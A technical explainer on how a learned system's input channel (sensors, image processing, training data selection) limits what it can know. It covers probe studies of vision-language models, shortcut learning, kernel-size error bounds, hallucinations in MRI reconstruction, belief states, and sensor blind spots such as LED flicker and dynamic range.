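# How the Input Channel Limits What a Learned System Can Know About Its World

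## What an input channel is and where knowledge is lost along it

A learned system is a program, usually a neural network, that acquires its behaviour from examples. Whether it drives a car or reads X-rays, it gets information about the world only through data. Its input channel is everything between its surroundings and the network's first layer: the sensor, the software that processes the sensor's recordings and, for training examples, the selection and labelling of the data.

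The world state is the set of facts about the surroundings that matter for the task, whether or not any sensor can detect them. An observation is what the channel delivers, such as an image. A system may use its observations to build an internal world model, the part of its internal state that tracks the world state and how it changes. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) uses separate notation for the world state and the system's estimate of it, in the case of an aircraft that steers itself from the gate to the runway. The aircraft's real position is x and y, and its own estimate is x̂ and ŷ. Steering decisions can use only the estimate, but the safety requirements concern the real position. The paper calls the difference between them the system's ignorance about the world, and safety depends on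 keeping it within a bound.

### One camera frame, from the road to the answer

Suppose a car with a forward camera is driving behind a truck whose left indicator is flashing. The car's software sends the camera's image and the question "Which of the truck's indicators is on?" to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text.

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, divide the camera's part of the route into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Light from the lamp passes through a lens and falls on an array of photosensitive elements. These measure the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), a quarter of the pixels record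 red, a quarter blue and half green. A circuit then turns the measurements into numbers. Many sensors do this one line at a time, so the top and bottom of a frame show slightly different moments. The camera records nothing between exposures. At 12 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves more than a metre from one frame to the next.

The raw numbers then go to an image signal processor. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps in rough order. The processor subtracts the sensor's built-in offset, replaces dead pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, reconstructs full colour at every pixel (demosaicing), suppresses noise, adjusts the white balance, corrects colour, compresses the range of brightness and encodes the file, often as a JPEG. Demosaicing gives each pixel three colour values where the sensor measured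 one, so two thirds of the colour values in the picture are estimates. Many processors also crop or shrink the image. Software at the end of the chain can also adjust the exposure, so the quality of one frame affects how the camera records the next.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside six models small enough to run on a car's hardware. Most of them first shrink any image above a size limit. A vision encoder then divides the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector translates those numbers into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. The numbers computed at each layer are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an observation produces is its representation.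 At the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the most probable one becomes the output.

A person cannot tell by looking at thousands of activations whether they encode "left", so researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a representation. For a question with two answers, the probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights and an offset learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe succeeds on images that were not in its training data, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

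The examples the model learned from came through a longer channel, because people chose and labelled them. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe one such channel in full in *nuScenes*. They drove two cars with identical sensor layouts through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras that deliver JPEG images of 1600 by 900 pixels at 12 frames a second with automatic exposure. From 15 hours of driving, they hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each that they found interesting. Annotators then labelled two frames per second, including only objects covered by at least one point from the radar or the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Choices like these shape the training distribution, which is how often each situation and combination of situations occurs in the training data. Those frequencies usually become the system's prior, which is what it assumes before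 it observes anything.

### Five faults behind one wrong answer

If the model answers "right" while the left indicator is flashing, the error alone does not show which component failed, as Theodoridis and colleagues point out. Counting the sensor and the training data as well, there are at least five possible sources of the error.

| Fault | How it leads to the answer "right" | Check that finds it |
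|---|---|---|
| The sensor never recorded the fact | The shutter opened in the dark half of the flash, and the model guessed | Compare the sensor's record with an independent measurement of the same scene |
| Processing removed it | Shrinking the image blended the distant lamp into the tail light next to it | Compare the data before and after each processing step |
| The system did not encode it | The lamp is plain in the processed image, but the activations do not separate left from right | Train linear probes on the representations |
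| The system encoded a spurious cue in its place | Trucks near the right kerb mostly signalled right in the training data, and the model goes by position | Test on scenes that break the link between the cue and the answer |
| The system encoded the fact and did not use it | A probe reads "left" at the last layer, and the model still outputs "right" | Compare the probe with the answer, then alter the activations and see whether the answer changes |

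No later stage can repair the first of these from the same frame. A truck whose indicator is between flashes looks the same in one frame as a truck that is not signalling, so both belong to the frame's feasible set, the world states that could have produced it. A run of frames would tell the two apart, provided the system keeps a belief state, a probability for each world state that it updates as observations arrive. Gaps of this kind are common in real recordings. *Far3Det* (Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues, 2022) found that 15.6% of the labelled objects in the nuScenes data had no lidar points on them. Some were behind other objects and some were too far away, but about a third had nothing in front of them.

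Losses in processing are easier to overlook because the resulting picture often looks better than the original data. Engineers designed most of the steps to please human viewers, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that a sequence of them can accumulate errors and discard information that later vision tasks need. Shrinking an image also discards detail. In the road scenes of Theodoridis and colleagues, a traffic barrel 30 metres away measures 34 by 43 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image. Halving the image's width and height reduces the barrel to about 17 by 21 pixels, and an indicator lamp at the same distance would have far fewer.

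To find out what a model fails to encode, the same team used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one fact. One set showed a pedestrian walking left or right, five metres from the camera. The models named the direction correctly in 45 to 53% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the last layer were only slightly better, at 60.5 to 66.7%. The information was lost inside the network, since the pedestrian was so close and large that the camera is unlikely to have missed the direction, and in two of the models a probe could still partly recover it midway through the vision encoder. A failed linear probe does not in general prove that a fact is absent, because the fact may be encoded in a form that no weighted sum can extract. This limitation matters much less at the last layer, because the model itself computes its output from those activations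 with a weighted sum.

The results for the truck's indicator were very different. With the truck five metres away, the model InternVL3.5 named the lit indicator correctly in 50.0% of cases, no better than chance, while a probe on its last layer was right in 99.9%. Two other models, with equally good probes, answered every question correctly. Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure when the visual features lack the needed information, and a cognitive failure when the information is there but the model doesn't use it to answer correctly. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes much the same division for models that read charts. A better vision encoder may help with perceptual failures, and better training of the link between visual features and words may help with cognitive ones.

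A successful probe does not prove that the model relies on the fact. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that look for hazards on construction sites, states that probe accuracy establishes only that information is available, and it intervenes in the model to test separately whether the model uses that information.

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable link to it in the world. A decision rule that relies on such a cue is a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information the robot needs to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. A shortcut becomes possible when I_train(T; Z) > 0, meaning that the cue carries some information about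 the task in the training distribution. The intended rule chooses A from U and T, but the shortcut uses Z in place of T and so ignores the instruction. Suppose every demonstration of opening a drawer took place at a wooden table and every demonstration of lifting a cup at a white one. A robot could then score perfectly by looking at the table. Telling it to lift the cup at the wooden table would show which rule it had learned.

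### Why a good test score does not rule these faults out

Developers usually test a system by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution, so the test can miss that the system has learned a rule that fails on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. No test drawn from the original distribution could have revealed this, since location and shape give the same answers there. The same paper describes a pneumonia detector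 that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

The problem extends beyond shortcuts to the whole channel, because test images normally come through the same lenses, processing and selection as the training images. A fact that the channel loses will lower the score only if the labels record it and no correlated cue stands in for it. Often the labels omit it too. The official nuScenes scoring excludes every labelled object with no lidar or radar return, a rule that *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still lists. (The count by Gupta and colleagues covers lidar alone, so some of their 15.6% may have radar returns and still be scored.) A detector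 is not penalized for missing an excluded object, although the car could still hit it.

A system can score well on a benchmark without seeing the scene it is tested on. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving planner's camera input with stored representations from earlier drives past the same spot, which could convey the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. It scored 91.1 out of 100 on the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the original with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. Benchmarks for image questions have a similar weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy when no image came with the question.

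Removing the cameras did lower the planner's score on Bench2Drive, which runs it along whole simulated routes from a standing start. It scored 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them. NAVSIMv1, by contrast, judges a single four-second plan, and the car's initial speed and braking already reveal much of what the human driver was about to do. Testing in unfamiliar places was no substitute for testing on whole routes. When Löwens and colleagues removed whole locations from the training data of the planner with cameras and tested it there, its score did not drop.

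Ordinary test scores are still useful for estimating how often a system will err as long as the same mix of situations arrives through the same channel. They provide little information about what happens when the mix or the channel changes.

### Judging the internal state as well as the output

Even if only behaviour can hurt anyone, a system that acts correctly still needs inspection, because it may lack the information that makes its action correct. In some test scenes, the planner without cameras stopped at a red light although it had no information about the light. In most of these scenes, the car was already braking when the test began, and the memory of a crosswalk ahead was enough for the planner to keep braking. If the car had arrived at full speed, nothing in the planner's input would have indicated that the light was red.

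Adding a safety monitor does not remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a guard that checks each action a self-driving car proposes before the car carries it out. Engineers can build such a guard by traditional methods and verify it thoroughly, but it simulates each action using the car's model of its surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the guard will approve the same path as the planner.

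Deciding whether a system understands its surroundings therefore requires judging both whether its outputs are correct and whether the internal state behind them matches the world closely enough for the decisions that depend on it. Evidence about the internal state is harder to get and seldom complete, as the limits of linear probes show, but it is the better guide to situations that no test has covered.

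## Working out what the channel can reveal at all

Some errors are certain before anyone trains a model. If two world states produce the same observation but require different answers, every system that receives that observation will be wrong about at least one of them. An engineer can search for such pairs from a description of the channel alone, and can calculate how large the error must be.

### The error that no estimator can avoid

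The channel turns a world state x and some noise e into an observation y = F(x, e). The feasible set of y is then every x that some permitted noise could have turned into y. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, measure the worst ambiguity of a channel by its worst-case kernel size K:

K = the greatest distance d(x, x′) between two world states for which F(x, e) = F(x′, e′) with some noise e and e′

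K is also the diameter of the largest feasible set. If no pair attains the greatest distance, K is the value that the distances approach. The engineer chooses d to suit the task, such as a distance in metres or the difference in brightness within one region of a scan.

Every estimator, meaning any rule that turns an observation into an answer, has a worst-case error of at least K/2. If world states x and x′ can both produce y, the estimator gives the same answer z in both cases. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′). The two errors therefore add up to at least the distance between the states, so the larger one is at least half that distance. Some pairs have distances arbitrarily close to K, which gives the bound of K/2. Picking the answer at random does not help on average, because the inequality holds for every answer the estimator might pick.

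This proof holds whatever the estimator's architecture, training data or computing power. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues also prove that the best possible worst-case error is at most K. The estimator that achieves this error returns the centre of the feasible set, the point whose distance to the farthest member is smallest.

A car's camera cannot determine a pedestrian's distance from apparent height alone, because a short person nearby can appear as tall as a taller person farther away. An object of height H at distance Z appears f·H/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.7 m at 34 m appears 50 pixels tall, and so does a child of 0.85 m at 17 m. An estimate based only on apparent height must be the same for both, so the worst-case error is at least 8.5 m, half the difference between the two distances. Only an estimate of 25.5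 m, which is 8.5 m off for each person, achieves that minimum. If the pedestrian could also be a toddler of 0.75 m at 15 m or a man of 2 m at 40 m, who also appear 50 pixels tall, the minimum rises to 12.5 m.

The limit applies to the observation as the engineer has described it, but a real image contains more than just a height. On a flat road, a camera mounted 1.5 m above the ground records the adult's feet 44 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet 88 pixels below it. This difference distinguishes the adult from the child unless a parked car hides their feet or the road slopes.

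A second camera 0.5 m to the side separates them without relying on the road. Each person appears at a slightly different horizontal position in the two images, and this shift, called the disparity, is f·B/Z for cameras a distance B apart. It is 14.7 pixels for the adult and 29.4 for the child. If the software measures disparity to within one pixel, the 14.7-pixel reading puts the person between 31.8 and 36.5 m away, and the 29.4-pixel reading between 16.4 and 17.6 m. Because of noise, both feasible sets still contain a range of distances, but the unavoidable error for these two readings falls from 8.5 m to at most 2.3 m.

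### Why software cannot replace the second camera

Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much an observation Y reduces uncertainty about a world state X on average. If a program computes Z from Y and has no other contact with X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y alone, it can carry no more information about X than Y does. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, note that the two amounts are equal exactly when Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X. Sharpening or enlarging an image may make a fact easier for later stages to extract, but it adds no information about the scene. The same holds for a trained neural network, because its output is computed from the pixels it receives.

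Trained networks nevertheless often answer correctly when the observation is ambiguous, because they rely on a prior. Suppose 95% of the people who appear 50 pixels tall are adults. A system that always answers "adult" is right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the person in front of the car. If all the adults stand at 34 m and all the children at 17 m, a system that always gives the distance as 34 m is right for every adult and 17 m wrong for every child, an average error of 0.85 m. The cautious answer, the midpoint of 25.5 m, is 8.5 m wrong for everyone. Training that minimizes the average error will therefore favour 34 m, even though it is wrong for every child.

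The average error also has a lower limit. In this example it is 0.85 m, because moving the answer one metre towards the child adds 0.95 m to the average error and removes only 0.05 m. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) proves a general version. It groups the examples in a dataset by the measurement they produce and averages the distances between examples in the same group. Half of this average kernel size is a lower limit on the average error of any method. A benchmark score near that limit may be the best the channel permits, but the remaining errors could still fall on the cases that matter most.

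### Invented detail in reconstructed images

Doctors and scientists routinely use estimators that output a whole image. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture. Measuring only some of them shortens the scan. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) lists greater patient comfort, shorter waiting lists and fewer motion artefacts among the benefits. Software then has to supply the frequencies the scanner did not measure.

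*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) divides an image into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a null component that leaves no trace in them, or a trace too weak to recover. Only a prior can supply the null component. If the prior is wrong, the reconstruction may contain hallucinations, which are structures that do not exist in the patient's body. An ordinary error map, which shows the difference between the reconstruction and the true image, mixes hallucinations with errors from noise or from a poor model of the scanner.

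The argument that such errors come from the measurement problem, and not from a flaw in particular networks, goes back to *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020). The kernel, or null space, is the set of differences between images that the scanner cannot register. If two images differ only by something in the null space, no method can recover both. If the difference leaves a faint trace in the measurements, a method can recover both only by turning that tiny change into a large change in the picture. Noise can then cause the same large change, so the method may show a tumour that is absent or obscure one that is present.

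In one experiment, adding random noise to a scan made a network called Deep MRI produce a false dark area. The researchers had picked the worst of 100 noise patterns for one trial, but in another a single random pattern was enough. A second network, trained on pictures of ellipses, erased a small bird and a logo that the researchers had added to the picture, and it distorted the ellipse directly above them. Changing the architecture does not solve the problem. In some cases the researchers analysed mathematically, networks had lower errors than older methods that do not learn from examples, but the greater the improvement, the more unstable the network became.

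*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) developed this into conditions that engineers can test. It considers channels y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, y is the measurement, and the noise e is always smaller than ε. An estimator hallucinates a detail if it receives a measurement of x and returns something close to x plus the detail. The false image must also be realistic, meaning that it could have been the true one. An estimator is consistent if applying f to its output reproduces the measurement to within the noise.

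A consistent estimator can hallucinate only details that are almost invisible in the measurements:

‖f(x + detail) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

The proof uses the triangle inequality again. Passing the true image through f gives a result within ε of the measurement. Because the estimator is consistent, passing the hallucinated image through f does too. The two results are therefore at most 2ε apart.

The bound does not cover estimators that contradict their own input, but a developer can detect those by comparing f(output) with the measurement. In *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) call hallucinations that contradict the data unacceptable and those that agree with it unavoidable to some extent. They describe null-space networks, which start from a conventional reconstruction and change only the part of the image that the sensor cannot register. These changes cannot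 introduce a contradiction with the data, but the network can still invent any structure that the sensor would have missed.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that a consistent estimator with realistic outputs will add a false detail to x if and only if it is too accurate on x + detail, the image that really has the detail. The condition covers the noise values under study for which a measurement of x + detail could equally be a measurement of x. For all of these values, the estimator's error on x + detail must be at most a threshold η, which is no more than half the size of the detail, and for at least one of them the output must include exactly x + detail. In the pedestrian example, a system that is exactly right about every adult is therefore wrong about every child. One can check the condition without knowing the truth about a new case, because it concerns only the estimator's accuracy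 on a reference image.

An estimator that is consistent, returns realistic images and gives nearly a single answer will, on some true images, hallucinate details of any size below half the diameter of the feasible set. Estimators whose output barely changes with noise have the same problem, so adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks stable, does not prevent it. A consistent estimator can avoid this by returning a set of answers spread widely enough to reflect the ambiguity. Reducing the ambiguity itself requires a different measurement, less noise or a narrower range of possible images.

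Clinical figures quoted by Iagaru and colleagues show that ratings of overall image quality reveal little about such errors. Hakim and colleagues compared standard MRI scans with accelerated scans reconstructed by a deep-learning method called Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it was at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, and in 27.3% artefacts were more pronounced. In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, although other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. Not every artefact looks like a lesion, so 84.8% is not the rate of false diagnoses.

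### Estimating the ambiguity from samples

Nobody can list every possible brain, so engineers have to estimate feasible sets from examples. The algorithm of Iagaru and colleagues needs a collection of realistic images, a model f of the channel and a noise level:

1. Pass every image in the collection through f.
2. For a given measurement y, keep the images whose simulated measurements lie within the noise of y.
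3. Calculate the distance between every two images that remain. The largest is the estimated diameter, and half of it is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any estimator.

As the collection grows, the estimate converges to the true diameter, provided that the sampling can reach every part of the set of possible images. The estimate never exceeds the true diameter, so a large estimate proves that the channel is ambiguous, but a small one does not prove that it is unambiguous. If a collection of people who appear 50 pixels tall contained only adults of about 1.7 m, the estimated diameter would be close to zero, because the child at 17 m would be missing from the calculation as well as from the training data.

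The team tried the approach on three imaging tasks. In the simplest, they shrank handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same type of network to restore them at three noise levels. Without noise, no two images in the collection had the same small version, so the estimated kernel size was zero, and the team found no hallucinations among the first 100 test images. Some appeared with noise of 0.3. With noise of 0.6 they were more frequent and worse, and the network turned a 4 into a 9 that was fully consistent with the blurred input. The team had left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images, but the network trained without noise restored these too, so their absence from training does not by itself explain the errors.

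The second task was brain MRI with an eightfold reduction in measurements. The automatic search failed here because, even for the closest pairs among more than 16,500 images, the measurements differed by more than noise could explain. The team instead made pairs by hand. They took a detail from one scan, removed the component that the scanner would have registered, and blended the rest into another scan. They added blood vessels, removed others, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) and inserted a cyst. The resulting images looked realistic, and their measurements hardly differed from those of the original scans. A standard reconstruction network showed none of the pasted details, so it would have missed the cyst even if a patient had really had it.

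A mass from another scan gave a different result. Much of it registered in the measurements, and after the team removed that part, the remainder no longer looked like the original, so a consistent network could not have invented the mass in its original form. The method can therefore rule out invention for some details and cast doubt on others, but it requires a known, linear model of the channel and a person to judge whether the altered image is realistic. The team also tested the numerical limit on 1,686 pairs with replaced ventricles. The network's worst-case error was usually higher than half the estimated diameter, but of the same order of magnitude.

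The third task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10 m per pixel to 2.5 m. With only 179 pairs of images, two whole scenes were very unlikely to share a feasible set, so the team cut the scenes into more than 160,000 small patches and searched those. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, had errors at the theoretical minimum. It predicted values near the centre of each feasible set, which produces blurred patches. The search also showed that some forest patches could have been farmland. However, a field in the middle of a forest is unlikely, and searching by patch ignores the surroundings. The search can therefore overstate the ambiguity of a whole scene even though it understates that of each patch.

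### Ambiguity over time

A car receives a stream of observations, and its own movements affect what arrives next. The standard model of this situation is the partially observed Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives a reward and an observation o, which has probability μ(o | s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

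The agent can summarize its whole history in its belief state, with b(s) as the probability of state s. Each step changes the belief twice:

- Predict: b̄(s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s
- Update: b′(s′) = μ(o | s′) · b̄(s′) / N, where N makes the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the prior probability that a pedestrian is standing in the fog ahead of a car is 0.5. A detector sounds an alarm in 80% of frames when someone is there and in 10% when nobody is. After an alarm, the probability that someone is there rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89. If the next frame is silent and nobody has moved, it falls to (0.2 × 0.89) / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.11) = 0.64. A system that discarded the alarm and restarted from 0.5 would compute 0.18 after the same silent frame.

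The prediction step matters if people can move. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of leaving between the two frames and nobody new can arrive. The probability that a pedestrian is present first drops from 0.89 to 0.80, and the lack of a detection in the second frame then lowers it to 0.47.

These figures assume that the detector's errors in successive frames are independent. If a signpost in the fog triggers the alarm in every frame, a hundred alarms are no better evidence of a pedestrian than one. "Signpost, no pedestrian" then stays in the feasible set however many frames the car records from the same place, but a system that treats the alarms as independent will soon assign a probability close to 1 to a pedestrian being there.

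### Worlds that no agent can tell apart

Rosas and colleagues asked how much any agent could learn through a given set of actions and observations. They define the agent's interface as the probabilities of all sequences of outcomes, given each sequence of actions. In a partially observed process, the outcomes are the observations and rewards. If two worlds have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however capable it is.

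The reason is short. An agent can base each action only on what it has done and observed so far. The probability of any complete history is the product of the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and the interface's probabilities of each outcome. Both are the same in the two worlds, so every history is equally likely in both, and so is every conclusion that the agent draws from it. Rosas and colleagues use this result to simplify simulations for testing AI agents, since a simulation needs to reproduce only the interface. (Whether real agents judge correctly that they are in a simulation is a matter for the section on overseeing them.)

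In an example adapted from their paper, a robot handles a shuffled deck of 52 cards, and its sensor registers only whether the top card is red or black. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. The cards have about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but only about 5 × 10¹⁴ patterns of red and black. The robot can learn the pattern by moving all the cards to the bottom one at a time, and it can then predict every colour until the next shuffle. It will never find out which red card is the ace of hearts, because swapping two red cards does not change any sensor reading.

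To describe what is learnable in general, Rosas and colleagues group together histories that give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. In the card example, the groups correspond to what the robot can know about the colour pattern and its position in it. The epsilon-transducer of the interface is a machine that remembers only the current group and updates it after each action and outcome. The team proves that it is the smallest model that predicts the interface perfectly using only the past. Merging the redundant states of any other such model, including one built from belief states about some imagined world, produces the epsilon-transducer. No agent can therefore use the interface to learn about a difference between worlds that does not affect the epsilon-transducer.

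This result sets an upper limit on what an agent can learn but doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will reach it. Researchers have also looked for belief states inside trained networks, which the section on testing the internal world model covers. The theory requires probabilities to be exactly equal, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work. Under the exact theory, two detectors with false-alarm rates of 10% and 10.1% have different interfaces, but in practice an agent would need around a million readings in empty scenes to tell them apart reliably.

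### Whether more data or a larger model removes the limit

Larger models trained on more data have repeatedly extracted facts that engineers had assumed were out of reach, so it is reasonable to doubt a claim that something is impossible. The engineer may have left a usable cue out of the description of the channel. For example, a toddler's head is larger in proportion to the body than an adult's, and a network with enough examples might learn to detect the difference in a figure 50 pixels tall. A calculation from height alone would then overstate the ambiguity of the image. But the network would be using information already in the pixels, so the limit for the complete image would still apply.

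A better prior helps further only if it rules out some world states, which makes the feasible sets smaller because they include only states that are possible. If children could not get onto a particular test track, a person 50 pixels tall would have to be an adult, and the ambiguity would disappear. Learning only that children are rare there would change the belief state but leave the child in the feasible set. Training data mostly supply this weaker kind of knowledge, since the absence of an event from a dataset does not show that it cannot happen.

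More data can raise the estimated limit. In Iagaru and colleagues' algorithm, each additional image can add a pair that the channel confuses but never remove one. The estimated kernel size for noiseless digits was zero only because no two images in the collection had the same small version.

| Change | Effect on the feasible set | Person who appears 50 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same observations | None | May use cues that a smaller model missed, up to the limit of the image |
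| Better knowledge of frequencies | None | The probability of "adult" becomes more accurate |
| Knowledge that a state is impossible | Shrinks | Without children on the track, only the adult remains |
| New sensor | Shrinks with the first reading | Disparity of 14.7 or 29.4 pixels |
| Exploratory action | Shrinks once the next observation arrives | Apparent height of 59 or 71 pixels after the car has moved 5 m |

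The last row needs no new hardware. When the car drives 5 m closer, a stationary adult at 34 m grows from 50 to 59 pixels, while a stationary child at 17 m grows from 50 to 71. The adult could reach 71 pixels only by moving 5 m towards the car in the same time, which means running as fast as the car is driving. Knowledge of how people move rules this out at ordinary road speeds.

A new sensor adds outcomes to the interface, and a new kind of action adds ways to influence them, so the system may be able to distinguish worlds that it couldn't before. However, an exploratory action takes time and may be risky. If a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 5 m to judge its distance from a child 17 m away, the move takes about a third of a second and uses up almost 30% of that distance. With two cameras, the car can judge the distance before it moves.

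## Checking what the sensor records and misses

Calculating what a channel can reveal requires an accurate description of the channel, starting with the sensor. Data sheets give resolution, frame rate and similar figures for a clean sensor in a laboratory. The same sensor may perform much worse behind a windscreen at dusk, so engineers have to measure it where it will be used. They also have to repeat the measurements, because sensors age and slip out of alignment (see the section on calibration drift).

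### A procedure for finding blind spots

The search is easier to organize around the system's decisions than around the sensor's specifications:

1. List the facts that each decision depends on, with the hardest conditions in which the system must know them. One entry for a car might be "whether the traffic light is red, from 80 m away, with the sun behind it".
2. Turn each fact into a pair of world states that require different actions, such as "red lamp on" and "red lamp off".
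3. For each property in the table below, calculate whether the two states would produce recordings that differ by more than the noise.
4. Stage both states with a target whose true state a second instrument measures. Record each many times, at random moments, and save the raw data so that later processing cannot hide or cause a fault.
5. Make one condition harder at a time until the recordings of the two states overlap, and note the distance, speed or light level at which that happens.

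| Property | World states that become indistinguishable | Test with a known target |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A 10 cm piece of debris 100 m away and a stain on the road, each about one pixel wide | Charts of ever finer lines, at the edges of the image as well as the centre |
| Sampling rate | A lamp that stayed off and one that flashed between two frames | A lamp that flashes at known times |
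| Exposure and timing | A narrow object in motion and a wider, blurred one at rest | A target moving at a known speed, and a row of LEDs that light up one after another |
| Dynamic range | A pedestrian in deep shadow and an empty shadow | Grey patches of known brightness beside a strong lamp |
| Spectral response | Two materials that reflect different wavelengths but give the same red, green and blue values | Samples with measured spectra, under several kinds of light |
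| Noise | A dark animal at night and bare asphalt | Patches that differ slightly in brightness, over hundreds of frames |
| Field of view and occlusion | A child behind a parked van and no child | A child-sized dummy, moved across a grid around the car |

The number of recordings limits how low a miss rate a test can support. If a target shows up in all of n independent recordings, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Supporting a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 recordings without a miss.

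Engineers underestimate noise most easily of all the sensor's properties, because its effect depends on the size of the target. If a pixel receives N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one frame to the next. If a pixel under street lamps receives 100 photons from asphalt and 95 from a dark dog, the difference of 5 is smaller than the random variation of 10. If the dog covers 400 pixels, the totals are 40,000 and 38,000, and the difference of 2,000 is much larger than the variation of 200. At eight times the distance, the dog covers only about six pixels. The difference shrinks to 31 and the variation is 25, so the dog is barely distinguishable from the road in a single frame.

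This problem may already restrict a commercial service. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company's camera-based taxis are limited after dark because of pets that are hard to see.

### A traffic light that is dark in most frames

Many LED lamps switch on and off too quickly for the eye to notice. Suppose a traffic light's LEDs pulse at 100 Hz and are lit 20% of the time. Each cycle lasts 10 ms, with 2 ms of light and 8 ms of darkness. A 1 ms exposure misses the light entirely if it starts during the first 7 ms of the dark phase, so at a random moment it has a 70% chance of recording a dead lamp. Another 20% of exposures catch part of a pulse, and only 10% fall wholly within one. In general, for an exposure t shorter than the dark phase,

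P(miss) = ((1 − D) · T − t) / T

where T is the length of the cycle and D is the share of it that is lit.

Additional frames help less than they would if each came at an independent random moment. In that case, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But a camera takes frames at regular intervals. At 12 frames a second, the rate of the nuScenes cameras, frames start 83.3 ms apart, which is eight and a third cycles of the lamp. The frames therefore sample only three points in the cycle, 3.3 ms apart. An exposure catches some light only if it starts within a 3 ms window, and in 10% of cases that window falls between two of the points. The lamp then stays dark in every frame until the camera's timing shifts relative to the lamp's. The problem is much worse at 25 frames a second, where the interval is exactly four cycles and a camera that misses the lamp once will keep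 missing it.

An exposure longer than 8 ms always catches some light, and one of 10 ms always catches exactly 2 ms of it. But in daylight an exposure this long can saturate an ordinary sensor, so designers need less sensitive pixels or a darker filter. Engineers can check the result by filming an LED with an adjustable pulse, confirming the pulse with a light meter fast enough to follow it, and comparing the share of dark frames with the share the formula predicts.

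### A scene that does not fit into one exposure

Dynamic range is the ratio of the brightest to the darkest light a sensor can record in one frame. Engineers usually give it in decibels, as 20 · log₁₀(ratio). A 12-bit linear sensor has 4,096 levels, so it spans about 72 dB at best, and noise reduces that. A road with a low sun ahead can span 120 dB, a ratio of a million to one.

Suppose the brightest part of that road scene measures 1,000,000 units, and the camera sets its exposure so that this just fits within its range. Each of its levels then covers 244 units, so a shaded stretch of road at 40 units and a pedestrian on it at 100 units are both recorded as zero. An exposure 244 times as long would distinguish them, but everything brighter than about 4,096 units would be recorded as the same white.

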